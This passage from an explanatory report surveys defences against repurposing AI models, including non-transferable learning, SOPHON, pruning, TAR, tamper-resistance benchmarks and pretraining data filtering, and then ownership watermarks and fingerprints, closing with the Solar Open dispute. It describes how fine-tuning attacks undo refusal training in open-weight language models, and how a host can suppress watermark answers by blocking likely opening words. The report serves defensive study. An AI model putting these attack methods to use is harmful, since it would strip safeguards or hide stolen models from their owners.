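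Outsiders reviewed the study's methods and results but didn't repeat it because, OpenAI says, the training took so many resources. One reviewer was METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, though METR's table lists eight. Several of the adopted recommendations led to improvements, including a clearer account of the attacker's computing, skills and data.

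METR's main criticism was that OpenAI hadn't published the scores at which it would consider a model "High" risk. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but didn't say what they were. Readers can therefore see that gpt-oss scored below o3, but not how close either came to the "High" threshold. The review also had limits. OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier draft before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

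By 2026, experts widely accepted that a developer should attack its own model before publishing the weights. The Singapore Consensus says that a worst-case assessment requires malicious fine-tuning, but that it remains unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Estimating it is harder because published weights stay available permanently, so an attacker can wait for better training methods and cheaper computing, which the developer cannot test today. But the attacker may have less reason to use an old model by then, because newer public ones will probably be better.

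Attackers can also benefit from training that others have paid for. METR notes that the review left out a case in which a biology start-up retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and then publishes the resulting model. A person with $1,000 could build on that model, and a limit on that person's budget would not account for the millions the start-up had already spent.

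## Training a model to resist being repurposed

Applicability authorisation makes a model useful only for permitted tasks. The protection is in the weights, so it remains when someone copies them. Early methods only made the network fail on other tasks in its released form. Later methods try to keep it failing as an attacker trains it further, which is much harder.

### Low error on one task, high error on another

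The non-transferable learning of Wang and colleagues starts from a simple objective:

L = L_S − min(β, α · L_T)

L_S is the error on the source domain and L_T the error on the target domain. Training minimises L, which lowers L_S and raises L_T. The constant α, set to 0.1, controls how much the target error counts, and β, set to 1, limits its total effect. Without this limit, training could keep raising the target error indefinitely instead of reducing the error on the permitted task. With these settings, raising L_T above 10 does not reduce L any further.

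Wang and colleagues saw that this might change only the output layer Ω and leave the feature extractor Φ much as it was. An attacker with a few labelled target images could then train a new output layer and recover the lost accuracy. They therefore multiplied the target error by a measure of how differently Φ describes the two domains:

L = L_S − min(β, α · L_T · L_dis)

L_dis is a scaled and capped version of the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between two sets of points. The discrepancy gives each pair of points a similarity of e^(−d²), where d is the distance between them. It then adds the average similarity within each domain and subtracts twice the average similarity between the domains. If Φ gave every source image one description and every target image another, the discrepancy would be 2 − 2e^(−d²), which is 0 when the descriptions are identical, 1.26 when they are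 one unit apart and 1.96 when they are two units apart. It cannot exceed 2, so moving the domains further apart soon brings little benefit.

On five sets of digit images, the method cut accuracy on the forbidden digits from between 27 and 97 per cent to between 7 and 19 per cent, where guessing would give 10. Accuracy on the permitted digits fell by only one or two percentage points. An owner who can't specify which domain to forbid can use a second version. In this version, an image generator produces distorted variants of her own data, and the network is trained to treat them all as forbidden. This was less reliable. A network trained on synthetic digits still correctly classified 39 per cent of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, down from 60 per cent.

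All these figures describe the network before anyone fine-tunes it on the forbidden domain. The team attacked its networks with six methods for removing watermarks, but the attacker never trained on labelled images from that domain. The protection is therefore aimed at someone who only runs the network on forbidden data.

This happens because the objective measures the target error only at the network's current weights, not after further training. It gives the same score to two networks with equally high error on the forbidden task, even if one needs ten updates to become accurate and the other needs ten thousand.

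### Simulating the attacker

In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on ten easy classes of photographs, used Wang and colleagues' method to forbid CIFAR-10, and then fine-tuned all the weights on CIFAR-10. The protected network reached 84.4 per cent accuracy, almost the same as the 84.8 per cent of an unprotected one.

Their own method includes a simulated attacker in the owner's training:

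1. Copy the network and fine-tune the copy on forbidden data for 50 updates, with a randomly chosen learning rate and batch size.
2. After each update, measure the copy's error on other forbidden images, and add up these errors.
3. Adjust the original network so that fine-tuned copies of it will do worse.
4. Train the original on its permitted task to repair any damage.

The owner repeats this 800 times. Some copies keep the whole network and others start with a new final layer, because a real attacker might do either. Calculating exactly how a change to the original affects a copy 50 updates later would take a lot of computation, so Deng and colleagues approximate it.

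The third step also needs a different loss function. A classifier normally learns by reducing the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label. Increasing the cross-entropy would make the network worse, but the gradient grows as the network gets worse, so training speeds up when it should settle down. In Deng and colleagues' trials, the loss sometimes jumped about or stopped being a valid number. They replaced it with the inverse cross-entropy, −log(1 − p), which the owner reduces. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes down the score of the correct label.

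| Probability of the correct label | Raising the cross-entropy | Lowering the inverse cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

A second substitute loss trains the network to give every label the same probability. The forbidden images don't need to be labelled, but this loss suppresses every classification task on them, while the inverse cross-entropy suppresses only the task whose labels the owner supplies. With the inverse cross-entropy, an owner could stop a face network from guessing people's race and still let it identify gender. For image generators that work by predicting and removing noise, a third loss trains the network to predict zero instead of the noise.

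Deng and colleagues then fine-tuned the protected network on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs, or 5,000 updates.

| Starting point | Accuracy on the forbidden task (%) |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 62.7 |
| Unprotected network | 84.8 |
| Non-transferable learning | 84.4 |
| SOPHON | 15.2 |

Protection lowered accuracy on the permitted task from 99.6 to 96.2 per cent. The team also protected an image generator against someone who wanted it to produce faces, which is much closer to Bob's deepfake project than any test on a classifier. After 20 epochs, the protected generator's error was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a generator trained from scratch. But its error had fallen from 0.892 after five epochs and was still falling, so the experiment doesn't show how low it would have gone.

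The attacker in Deng and colleagues' main test used an optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into changes to the weights) called Momentum. When they attacked the classifier with three other optimisers, accuracy was still climbing after 20 epochs, so they trained for another 30. Accuracy then reached 75.6 per cent with Adam and 78.8 per cent with Adadelta. With Adagrad it averaged 49.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 32 points across five runs, which suggests that the attack overcame the protection in some runs but not in others.

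Deng and colleagues describe these results as slightly better than training from scratch, at ten times the effort. That seems generous to SOPHON, because the attacker gained 10 to 13 points over the from-scratch baseline and the extra effort was a few dozen passes through a small dataset. Under their definition, an attacker who beats the baseline has partly succeeded. SOPHON had simulated attackers who made 50 updates, and it delayed but did not stop one who trained for longer.

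### Pruning the weights

Ding and colleagues argue that resisting fine-tuning requires a more drastic change than adjusting weights, so they also remove some. In a preliminary trial, they zeroed the smallest weights in a network trained on USPS, a set of digits scanned from envelopes. Heavy pruning made the network less useful for other tasks, though mild pruning sometimes made it more useful. Removing many weights at once also badly damaged its accuracy on USPS. They therefore needed to consider both USPS and the other tasks when choosing weights, and to let the network recover as they removed them.

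Their loss has three parts:

L = L_S + R_T + R_Φ

L_S is again the error on the permitted task. R_T is −min(β, α · L_T), the term from non-transferable learning that rewards a high error on the forbidden task. R_Φ deals with a loophole in R_T. Suppose a network calls every 3 an 8 and every 8 a 3. Its error on these digits could hardly be higher, but it has separated them perfectly, and an attacker only has to swap the labels. The third term therefore looks at the features and makes the classes hard to separate:

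R_Φ = γ · (total distance of class averages from their centre) / (total distance of examples from their own class average)

The constant γ sets the strength of this term. If each feature is a single number, the effect is easy to see.

| | Features of class A | Features of class B | Class averages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well separated | 1 and 3 | 7 and 9 | 2 and 8 | 6/4 = 1.5 |
| Blurred | 3 and 7 | 4 and 8 | 5 and 6 | 1/8 = 0.125 |

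Any cut-off between 3 and 7 separates the classes in the first row, but no cut-off separates them in the second. Ding and colleagues prove that, for two classes of equal size, some network minimises the term and makes the classes indistinguishable. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find this network, or that an attacker couldn't separate the classes again by changing Φ.

The pruning uses a standard optimisation technique, the alternating direction method of multipliers. It keeps a working set of weights W, a second set Z that contains many zeros, and a running record U of the differences between them. Each round has three steps:

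1. Train W to reduce the three-part loss, with a penalty for moving away from Z − U.
2. Set Z to W + U, then move every entry towards zero by a fixed amount. Entries smaller than this amount become exactly zero. If the amount is 0.1, an entry of 0.50 becomes 0.40 and one of 0.07 becomes 0.
3. Add W − Z to U, so that a difference that persists has a stronger effect in the next round.

Training and removal alternate until enough weights are zero, by default up to 99 per cent. The training between removals lets the remaining weights take over what the removed ones did for the permitted task.

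Ding and colleagues report an average score of −0.54 on their learning-curve measure, where a negative score means that the stolen network did worse than one trained from scratch. The 20 scores they print for one type of network on pairs of digit datasets average about −0.40, so the −0.54 presumably includes other experiments. Both averages are far better for the owner than those of non-transferable learning (1.04 on the same 20 pairs) and CUTI, a later method of the same kind (1.27).

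Four of the 20 scores for pruning are positive. The two largest, 0.50 and 0.51, are for networks transferred in either direction between SVHN, a dataset of house numbers from street photographs, and a dataset of synthetic images of coloured digits. The two datasets look much alike, so a network that performs well on one already has most of the features it needs for the other, and pruning can't remove those features without ruining the permitted task.

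In another test, the owner permitted MNIST and forbade USPS, and the attacker fine-tuned the whole network on 10 per cent of the USPS training data. The table gives the attacker's accuracy in per cent.

| Learning rate | Non-transferable learning | CUTI | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 79 | 56 | 29 |
| 0.0001 | 73 | 95 | 32 |
| 0.00001 | 60 | 96 | 21 |

The first row, where CUTI looks moderately effective, overstates its protection, because an attacker can try all three learning rates and keep the best result. This gives him 79, 96 and 32 per cent against the three methods, so pruning is clearly the strongest here. However, a tenth of USPS is only about 730 images, so the attacker made roughly 90 updates, whereas the optimisers that overcame SOPHON needed thousands.

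Pruning was less effective on photographs. Ding and colleagues used ImageNette, which has ten easily distinguished classes, and ImageWoof, which has ten breeds of dog. Ordinary training gave 83.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNette and 64.8 per cent on ImageWoof. When they permitted ImageNette and forbade ImageWoof, the attacker reached 43.7 per cent on ImageWoof, and the owner's accuracy on ImageNette fell by only 1.6 points. When they permitted ImageWoof and forbade ImageNette, the attacker reached 68.7 per cent on ImageNette, and the owner's accuracy on ImageWoof fell by 6.2 points.

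The method also left more usable features in networks trained by self-supervised learning, which uses unlabelled images. This is a significant weakness because companies often train general-purpose vision models this way. Ding and colleagues suggest that self-supervised training already separates classes more strongly before the method is applied. They also warn that the method is sensitive to its settings, so an owner may have to experiment to make it work.

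### Five methods in one benchmark

Researchers who propose a defence usually also choose the attacks used to test it. In 2025, Hong and colleagues tested five defences under the same conditions. Besides the methods already described, they included H-NTL, which trains the network to rely on the style of forbidden images instead of their content, and CUPI, a successor to CUTI. They used CIFAR and STL photographs and gave the attacker 10 per cent of the training data and up to 50 epochs of training.

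The table shows accuracy on the forbidden domain before any attack and after the most successful attack with each type of data.

| Method | Before attack (%) | Labelled target data (%) | Unlabelled target data (%) | Source data only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-transferable learning | 9.9 | 37.8 | 52.8 | 44.3 |
| CUTI | 10.7 | 15.9 | 63.8 | 61.0 |
| H-NTL | 9.9 | 53.3 | 42.1 | 63.7 |
| SOPHON | 24.8 | 72.9 | 56.7 | 60.1 |
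| CUPI | 11.3 | 58.4 | 43.6 | 60.6 |

An unprotected network scored 65.7 per cent on the forbidden domain without any fine-tuning. SOPHON was the only one of the five defences designed to resist fine-tuning on labelled target data, but it resisted this least well, and its score on the forbidden domain rose above 65.7 per cent. It also reduced accuracy on the owner's permitted task to 69.5 per cent, compared with 88.2 for the unprotected network.

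The attacker's training probably broke the network, which would explain CUTI's 15.9 per cent. The same attack reduced accuracy on the permitted domain from 85.1 to 13.3 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. A more careful attacker might well do better here, since Ding and colleagues got 96 per cent against CUTI on digits once they found a suitable learning rate. Hong and colleagues' attack results also lack a from-scratch baseline, so it is hard to say how much the stolen weights helped the attacker.

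Wang and colleagues had predicted that methods for adapting a network with unlabelled target data would fail against their defence. Hong and colleagues tried six such methods, and the best raised accuracy from 9.9 to 52.8 per cent. Bob could mount such an attack with unlabelled pictures from his own camera.

The last column is the most surprising, because the attacker had no data from the forbidden domain. These results come from TransNTL, an attack some of the same researchers published in 2024. Ordinary fine-tuning on source data had failed to break non-transferable learning, even with 30 per cent of the owner's data. TransNTL needs less than 10 per cent. It exploits a weakness in protected networks, which also do badly on slightly altered versions of permitted images. The attacker records the network's outputs for the original images and trains it to give the same outputs for the altered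 versions, which repairs the weakness but also removes most of the protection.

As a remedy, TransNTL also proposes training the network to handle altered images correctly before its release. *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising* (2025) considers attackers who can't change the weights and instead disguise the data they submit.

On difficult datasets, the defences sometimes left the model performing very badly even on the data it was permitted to handle. One such dataset is DomainNet, which contains photographs, sketches and other kinds of picture in many classes. An ordinary network scored 45.6 per cent on the permitted part, while one trained with non-transferable learning scored 7.6 per cent and one protected by CUPI scored 0.8 per cent.

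Hong and colleagues describe pruning in their survey but didn't include it in these tests. The evidence that pruning withstands fine-tuning comes mainly from Ding and colleagues, whose attacker used standard methods and had labelled target data. An independent test would need to include longer training and attacks like TransNTL.

### Language models with public weights

A developer who publishes a language model gives everyone the same access to it that Bob has to the model in his camera. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can then undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

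In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues proposed tamper-resistant training, or TAR, which resembles SOPHON. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes TAR's loss as the sum of two parts. The first part measures how strongly the model prefers harmful answers to refusals after the owner simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning. The second part keeps the model useful by penalising errors on harmless text and any change in the internal values that the original model produced for that text.

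*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites two later studies in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. The paper leaves TAR out of its own comparison, partly because the method was resource-intensive and hard to run.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 public models against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings for each pairing. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this rule, the results would have included an attack on Qwen3-8B that cut its test score from 59 to 18 per cent.

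For each of the 21 models, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 with extra protection. TAR, one of these protections, lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the protected model scored only about 18 per cent on the general test before any attack, compared with about 45 per cent for ordinary Llama. Most of this loss came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format. An owner would give up much of the model's usefulness for a small gain in safety.

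Hossain and colleagues also ran their own tests of seven defences on three models, and all seven largely failed against full-strength attacks. Some worked much better against a weaker attacker. When the attacker could make at most 64 updates and only 2 per cent of the attacker's data was harmful, a carefully tuned version of a defence called Booster cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every tuned defence. A developer who published only the result against the weaker attacker would seem to have solved the problem.

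This may help to explain a discrepancy that Hossain and colleagues cite from an earlier review. Papers that propose defences often claim that the defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers find that they resist only several hundred. Larger models seem no safer. In a smaller trial with 64 harmful examples, a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with 8 billion.

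Some attackers don't need to fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and SEAM, a defence that arranges the weights so that an update that improves harmful answers makes the model worse at ordinary ones. Two methods that need little compute and no fine-tuning still got harmful answers from the protected models. On the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, the more effective method raised the success rate against SEAM from 2 to 73 per cent on one set of requests, and against TAR from 5 to 26 per cent. These rates somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because a request counted as a success if any of up to 96 variations worked. Kuo and colleagues conclude that such defences suppress harmful answers but leave the underlying knowledge in place.

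### Protection from the start of training

All these defences modify a model that has already been trained. A developer can also act earlier, during pre-training, when a language model learns from a huge body of general text.

*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a secret "mask" that selects a subset of the weights during pre-training. The owner can later fine-tune the model well by updating only that subset. Someone without the mask has to update all the weights and gets substantially worse results on standard language tasks. In tests on two small models, GPT-2 and TinyLlama, the method had this effect without harming the original model's quality. It would hinder harmless fine-tuning by anyone without the mask as much as harmful fine-tuning, and the reported tests cover only standard fine-tuning.

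O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent the model from ever learning the forbidden subject. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing text related to biological weapons. A program first searched each document for terms on a blocklist. Over 91 per cent of the pre-training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in. In the stricter version, the researchers discarded the rest. In the milder one, they used a second program to review the flagged documents in the last stage of training, and put back those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

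The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, but much worse on questions about the removed subject. The team then attacked them by fine-tuning on scientific papers on that subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards did.

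O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this budget is modest. Each attack took about 17 hours on two NVIDIA H200 processors, which someone could probably rent for around a hundred dollars. They expect data to be harder to obtain than computing power. The research collection that supplied their papers, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of dangerous material would need rarer expertise. This obstacle would last only until someone published such a collection.

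Filtering has other limits:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in front of it, for instance through a web search. Adding circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal values when it processes the forbidden subject, prevented this until the attacker also fine-tuned the model. No combination of defences in the study withstood both together.
- It doesn't seem to work for general tendencies such as abusive language. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model from another team, trained without toxic text, was not consistently harder to fine-tune than an unfiltered one.
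- The models were small and less capable than other public models of similar size, and the tests consisted of multiple-choice questions about harmless related facts. Such tests can mislead. On the original version of one, always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent, so the team removed questions that other models could answer without reading them.
- The developer has to choose the forbidden subject before training begins. Like TEESlice, filtering can't protect a finished model.

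O'Brien and colleagues also taught the models false biology, hoping to confuse an attacker further. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often improved the models' scores on the forbidden subject, perhaps because even false biology helped them recognise plausible answers.

### Is the knowledge gone or only hidden?

A protected network can fail at a forbidden task because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because something prevents it from using the knowledge it contains. An attacker can recover blocked knowledge by removing the obstacle, but he needs his own data to supply knowledge that is missing.

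One way to tell whether a defence removed an ability or only suppressed it is to train the network on material unrelated to the forbidden task. If the ability comes back, the network must still have had it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles. Models protected only by circuit breaking quickly recovered their knowledge of the forbidden subject, while the scores of models trained on filtered data didn't change. TransNTL gives similar evidence about image classifiers. The attacker supplies no forbidden images, so the recovered accuracy must come from what the network already learned on the owner's data.

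A network that merely lacked knowledge of a task should learn it about as fast as one that starts from random weights, which contain no knowledge of any task. SOPHON's accuracy of 15.2 per cent, against 62.7 from scratch, therefore points to an obstacle to training. Deng and colleagues describe their aim as trapping the network at a point from which training can't easily escape. Once two of the optimisers escaped, accuracy rose well above the from-scratch baseline, which suggests that much of the useful knowledge had survived.

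The negative scores for pruning suggest an obstacle too. Pruning may also remove some knowledge, because setting a weight to zero destroys the information in it. Ding and colleagues' experiments can't separate the two effects because the attacker stopped training after 30 epochs. If his accuracy eventually levelled off at the from-scratch baseline, that would be good evidence of removal, but if it rose higher, the pruned network would still be worth stealing.

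Owners probably can't remove knowledge that the permitted task also needs. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise scientific facts because a model learns them from a small number of documents, whereas a general tendency doesn't come from any such small set. The same reasoning fits the digit datasets, where almost everything a network learns from house numbers also helps it read synthetic digits. Alice's network has to tell faces apart. If Bob's project also involves faces, she can slow him down, but she can't remove the knowledge he wants and still sell a working camera.

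## Proving that a copy was stolen

An owner who expects someone to copy her model can prepare to prove where the copy came from. Ownership verification gives her evidence to take to a court, the website hosting the copy or the thief's customers.

The evidence can be a watermark or a fingerprint. A watermark is something the owner adds to the model before release, for example by training it to give an odd answer to a secret question. A fingerprint is a property the owner measures in the unmodified model, such as a pattern in its weights. Research on language models often uses "fingerprint" for both. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) calls the added kind "invasive" and the measured kind "intrinsic".

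The owner has to add a watermark before the theft, and adding it may make the model slightly worse. A fingerprint leaves the model unchanged, and she can measure it after the theft because she still has the original. However, because she chose the watermark, she can calculate how likely an unrelated model is to share it. With a fingerprint, she has to estimate this by testing many unrelated models.

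### How many matches are enough

Suppose Alice's model sorts images into ten classes. She picks 20 unusual images, draws a label for each at random, and trains the model to give those labels. Later she shows the images to a suspect model. An unrelated model has a one in ten chance of matching each label, so its chance of at least k matches out of n is

P(at least k) = Σᵢ C(n, i) · 0.1ⁱ · 0.9ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

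where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i labels match. With 20 images, an unrelated model gets two matches on average.

| Matches out of 20 | Chance for an unrelated model |
|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1 in 23 |
| 8 or more | 1 in 2,400 |
| 10 or more | 1 in 140,000 |

A copy that has lost half its secret answers is therefore still easy to recognise. But the number of matches Alice should require depends on how many models she tests. If she checks 10,000 unrelated models and accepts eight matches as proof, she will wrongly accuse about four of their makers.

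Choosing the labels at random makes accidental matches less likely. If Alice had picked labels that seemed to suit the images, an unrelated model might match each one 30 per cent of the time, and the chance of ten or more matches would rise to about 1 in 21.

Alice also has to finalise her list before the suspect model appears. Otherwise, a dishonest accuser could query a rival's model first, note its odd answers and then present them as a watermark. Alice can rule this out by publishing a hash of her list when she releases her model and revealing the list only when she makes a claim.

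### Applying the test to each attacker

The evidence is useful only if Alice can access the suspect model, the mark survives in it, unrelated models don't match the mark, and someone acts on the result.

| Condition | Edge user with a private copy | Administrator who sells a copy | Extraction attacker with a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner can examine the suspect | No | Only if the buyer publishes it or sells access | Only if he publishes it or sells access |
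| The mark survives | Probably, if he leaves the model alone | Depends on what the buyer does to the weights or answers | Not in the weights; in the answers only if the ones he collected carry it |
| Unrelated models don't match | Others built on the same public model may match | The same | Others trained on the victim's published answers may match |
| Somebody acts | Nobody knows about the copy | A court or hosting site might | The provider can close his accounts, but its legal claim is less certain |

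Ownership verification is almost useless against Bob while he keeps his copy at home. If he later sells a service built on it, Alice can query that service, but her secret labels would prove nothing if Bob has replaced the output layer to suit his new task. A fingerprint of the feature extractor's weights might survive, but she can't measure it through the service.

A sold or leaked copy is easier to examine if it becomes public. In 2024 an anonymous user posted a language model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. Nasery and colleagues note that it was a company's internal model that the company had shared privately with early users.

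The tests an owner can run depend on their access to the suspected copy. According to *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026), a method called HuRef needs only the model's weights, REEF needs the internal values the model produces as it runs, and ProFLingo and LLMmap need only its answers. An owner who has prepared only a weight fingerprint therefore cannot test a copy on somebody else's server.

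The third condition is harder to meet if Alice fine-tuned a public model. Any other company's fine-tuned version of that model will have similar weights, so a close match may show only that both versions started from the same public model.

### Fine-tuning, pruning and merging

Thieves may change a model simply to make it more useful. Merging, for example, combines the weights of two models to get some of the abilities of both. A good test has to recognise the changed copy without matching unrelated models.

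*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) tests fingerprinting methods on LeafBench, a benchmark of 149 language models with 1.1 to 14 billion weights. One of its two measures scores a method only at settings where it wrongly matches at most 5 per cent of unrelated pairs.

A false-positive rate of 5 per cent may be tolerable when an owner already has reason to suspect a particular model, but it is far too high for a search. If a website held a million models, 100 of them stolen, a test with that rate would flag about 50,000 innocent models and at most 100 stolen ones. The paper on spectral fingerprinting says that false matches in large collections need further study.

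*FPEdit* (2025) reports no false positives for its watermark. This is encouraging, but a small test can't establish that the rate is very low. Even if 300 unrelated models were tested and none matched, the true false-positive rate could still be about 1 per cent.

Fine-tuning is the traditional test of whether a fingerprint or watermark survives, according to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025). Some weight fingerprints pass it easily. In one experiment in *SELF* (2025), which proposes such a fingerprint, an attacker fine-tuned Llama 2 specifically to move its fingerprint away from the original's. The model's performance deteriorated badly, but its fingerprint stayed close. Watermarks can be more fragile. In tests reported in *EverTracer* (2025), further fine-tuning removed all the secret answers from some of them.

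Heavy pruning weakens weight fingerprints. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested Sheared-Llama, a model made by removing whole parts of Llama 2 and training the rest further. PCS, a fingerprint that compares weights, showed almost no similarity to the original. Another, ICS, stayed below 0.58, where 1 is a perfect match.

Tests of watermarks often use much gentler pruning. *EverTracer* removed 5 or 20 per cent, depending on the technique, and *CTCC* (2025) removed 10 or 20 per cent. Good results at those levels are weak evidence that a watermark would survive the heavier pruning of a thief who wants a much smaller model.

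Merging a stolen model with another one weakens its watermark. *FPEdit* describes mixing a marked Llama 2 with the unmarked chat version in different proportions, and fewer of the watermark's secret answers survived as the unmarked share grew. A larger unmarked share also leaves less of the stolen model, but the thief may not mind if both models are good.

### Distilled copies

A surrogate has entirely new weights, so a weight fingerprint can't show that it was copied. A watermark made of secret questions usually fails too, because the attacker never asks them, so the surrogate never learns the answers.

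*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) proposes PROSE, which ties the mark to a whole subject instead of a few exact questions. To test it, the researchers trained a copy on 1,000 answers from a marked model with 3 billion weights. They could identify the copy when only 50 of the questions (5 per cent) came from the chosen subject. Five other schemes failed at every proportion tested.

This looks like the right approach against an extraction attacker who wants the model's general ability, since he is bound to ask some questions about the owner's chosen subject, such as mathematics. It may not work against someone who needs the model for one narrow job.

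A positive result would show where a model's training data came from, but not who collected it. If a customer posts marked answers online and another company trains on them, that company's model may acquire the mark without anyone there having queried the original. This is one reason account records were so important in Anthropic's accusations.

Without either kind of evidence, outsiders have little basis for judging whether a model was stolen. In July 2026, American officials claimed that Moonshot had distilled an American model to make Kimi K3. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that AI researchers objected that there was no evidence.

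### Hosts that hide the mark

Nasery and colleagues consider a thief who has the watermarked weights, sells access to the model and may try to defeat the watermark. He knows how the watermarking method works but not the secret questions, and the owner can test the model only by sending it queries.

One simple attack changes how the model chooses the first few words of each answer. For example, if the secret question is "What is the capital of France?" and the secret answer is "Paris", the model's most likely opening words might be "Paris", "paris" and "The". If the host blocks the top two, the answer begins with "The" and gives the capital a few words later. Customers still get a correct answer, but a verifier who checks only how it begins will find no match.

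The owner can respond by looking for "Paris" anywhere in the answer. This is harder to evade, but an unrelated model is also more likely to match. The host can then use stronger suppression, applying it only where the model is suspiciously confident, as models tend to be about memorised answers. This limits the damage to ordinary answers.

Some other schemes use secret questions that look like random strings of characters, so the host can filter them out. Others leave a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, but a host who collects enough answers can learn part of the pattern and suppress it.

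Nasery and colleagues attacked ten schemes and measured the share of secret queries that no longer produced a match. That share was 100 per cent for eight schemes, including the one in *FPEdit*, 94 per cent for EditMF and 65 per cent for DSWatermark. The attacks reduced quality for customers only slightly.

The paper's summary says the attacks can completely bypass authentication for all ten, which seems too strong for DSWatermark. If 35 per cent of secret queries still work, an owner may only need to send more of them. In the ten-class example, an unrelated model would match at least 35 of 100 labels less than once in ten billion tries.

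These attacks also work by controlling what leaves the server. They don't help a thief who publishes the weights, because the owner can then run the model herself without the host's filters.

This kind of evidence depends on secrecy. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) tested its method against attackers with different levels of knowledge. Those who knew the exact prompts and expected answers could fine-tune the model to evade detection completely, but nearly all copies remained detectable when attackers knew only the general method. An owner who reveals her prompts to prove one case may therefore be unable to use them again, so she should prepare several sets and disclose one at a time.

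### The Solar Open dispute

A badly chosen test can lead people to accuse an innocent company. On 1 January 2026 Ko Seok-hyun, head of the South Korean start-up Sionic AI, claimed that another Korean company, Upstage, had derived its language model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese firm Zhipu AI. GLM's weights are public, so copying them would not have been theft. But Upstage was competing in a government programme that required teams to train their models from scratch, and the government was about to eliminate one of the five teams.

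Ko had compared the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the numbers passing through each layer. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he found them 96.8 per cent similar in some sections.

Upstage replied the next day. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed about 70 people from industry and government training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. About 2,000 more watched online, Digital Today reported. Kim said that LayerNorm weights look similar in most language models. He also said that only 41 per cent of the tokens in Solar's vocabulary appeared in the other model's, whereas related models usually share over 70 per cent.

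He was right about LayerNorm. Ko had used cosine similarity, which compares only directions. LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and stay mostly positive, so any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction. For example, the lists (1.2, 0.8, 1.0) and (1.1, 1.1, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting each list's average, which is 1 in both cases, leaves (0.2, −0.2, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, −0.2), whose cosine similarity is zero. Cosine similarity calculated after this subtraction is called the Pearson correlation.

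Sionic AI later repeated the comparison with both measures and published the results in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. For each pair of models, the table gives the figures for the layer where the two looked most alike.

| Pair | Known relationship | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | INTELLECT-3 is a fine-tuned GLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
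| Solar and Phi | None | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM and Phi | None | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Phi is a Microsoft model with no connection to either company, and it scored as high on Ko's original measure as the model he suspected. If he had tested Phi first, he would probably not have made the accusation. He apologised on 3 January, explaining that he had gone public before checking further because the model was a matter of national interest.

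Kim said that the LayerNorm weights made up only about 0.0004 per cent of the model, and that the remaining 99.9996 per cent was completely different from other models. The second claim doesn't follow, because Ko hadn't compared those remaining weights. Sionic AI didn't clear Upstage in its new analysis. It said that LayerNorm weights alone can't settle the question and recommended HuRef and REEF. The training records were better evidence, because they bear directly on whether the model was trained from scratch. Afterwards, according to VentureSquare's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention*, the Korean industry called for a scientific and transparent system for checking such claims.

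### Courts and public pressure

On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, against Yiruike, the company behind the camera app B612. The case concerned a Douyin model that turned photographs into comic-style pictures. MLex's *ByteDance's Douyin wins appeal to safeguard its AI model via competition law* (2025) reports that the court found the model's architecture and parameters in B612.

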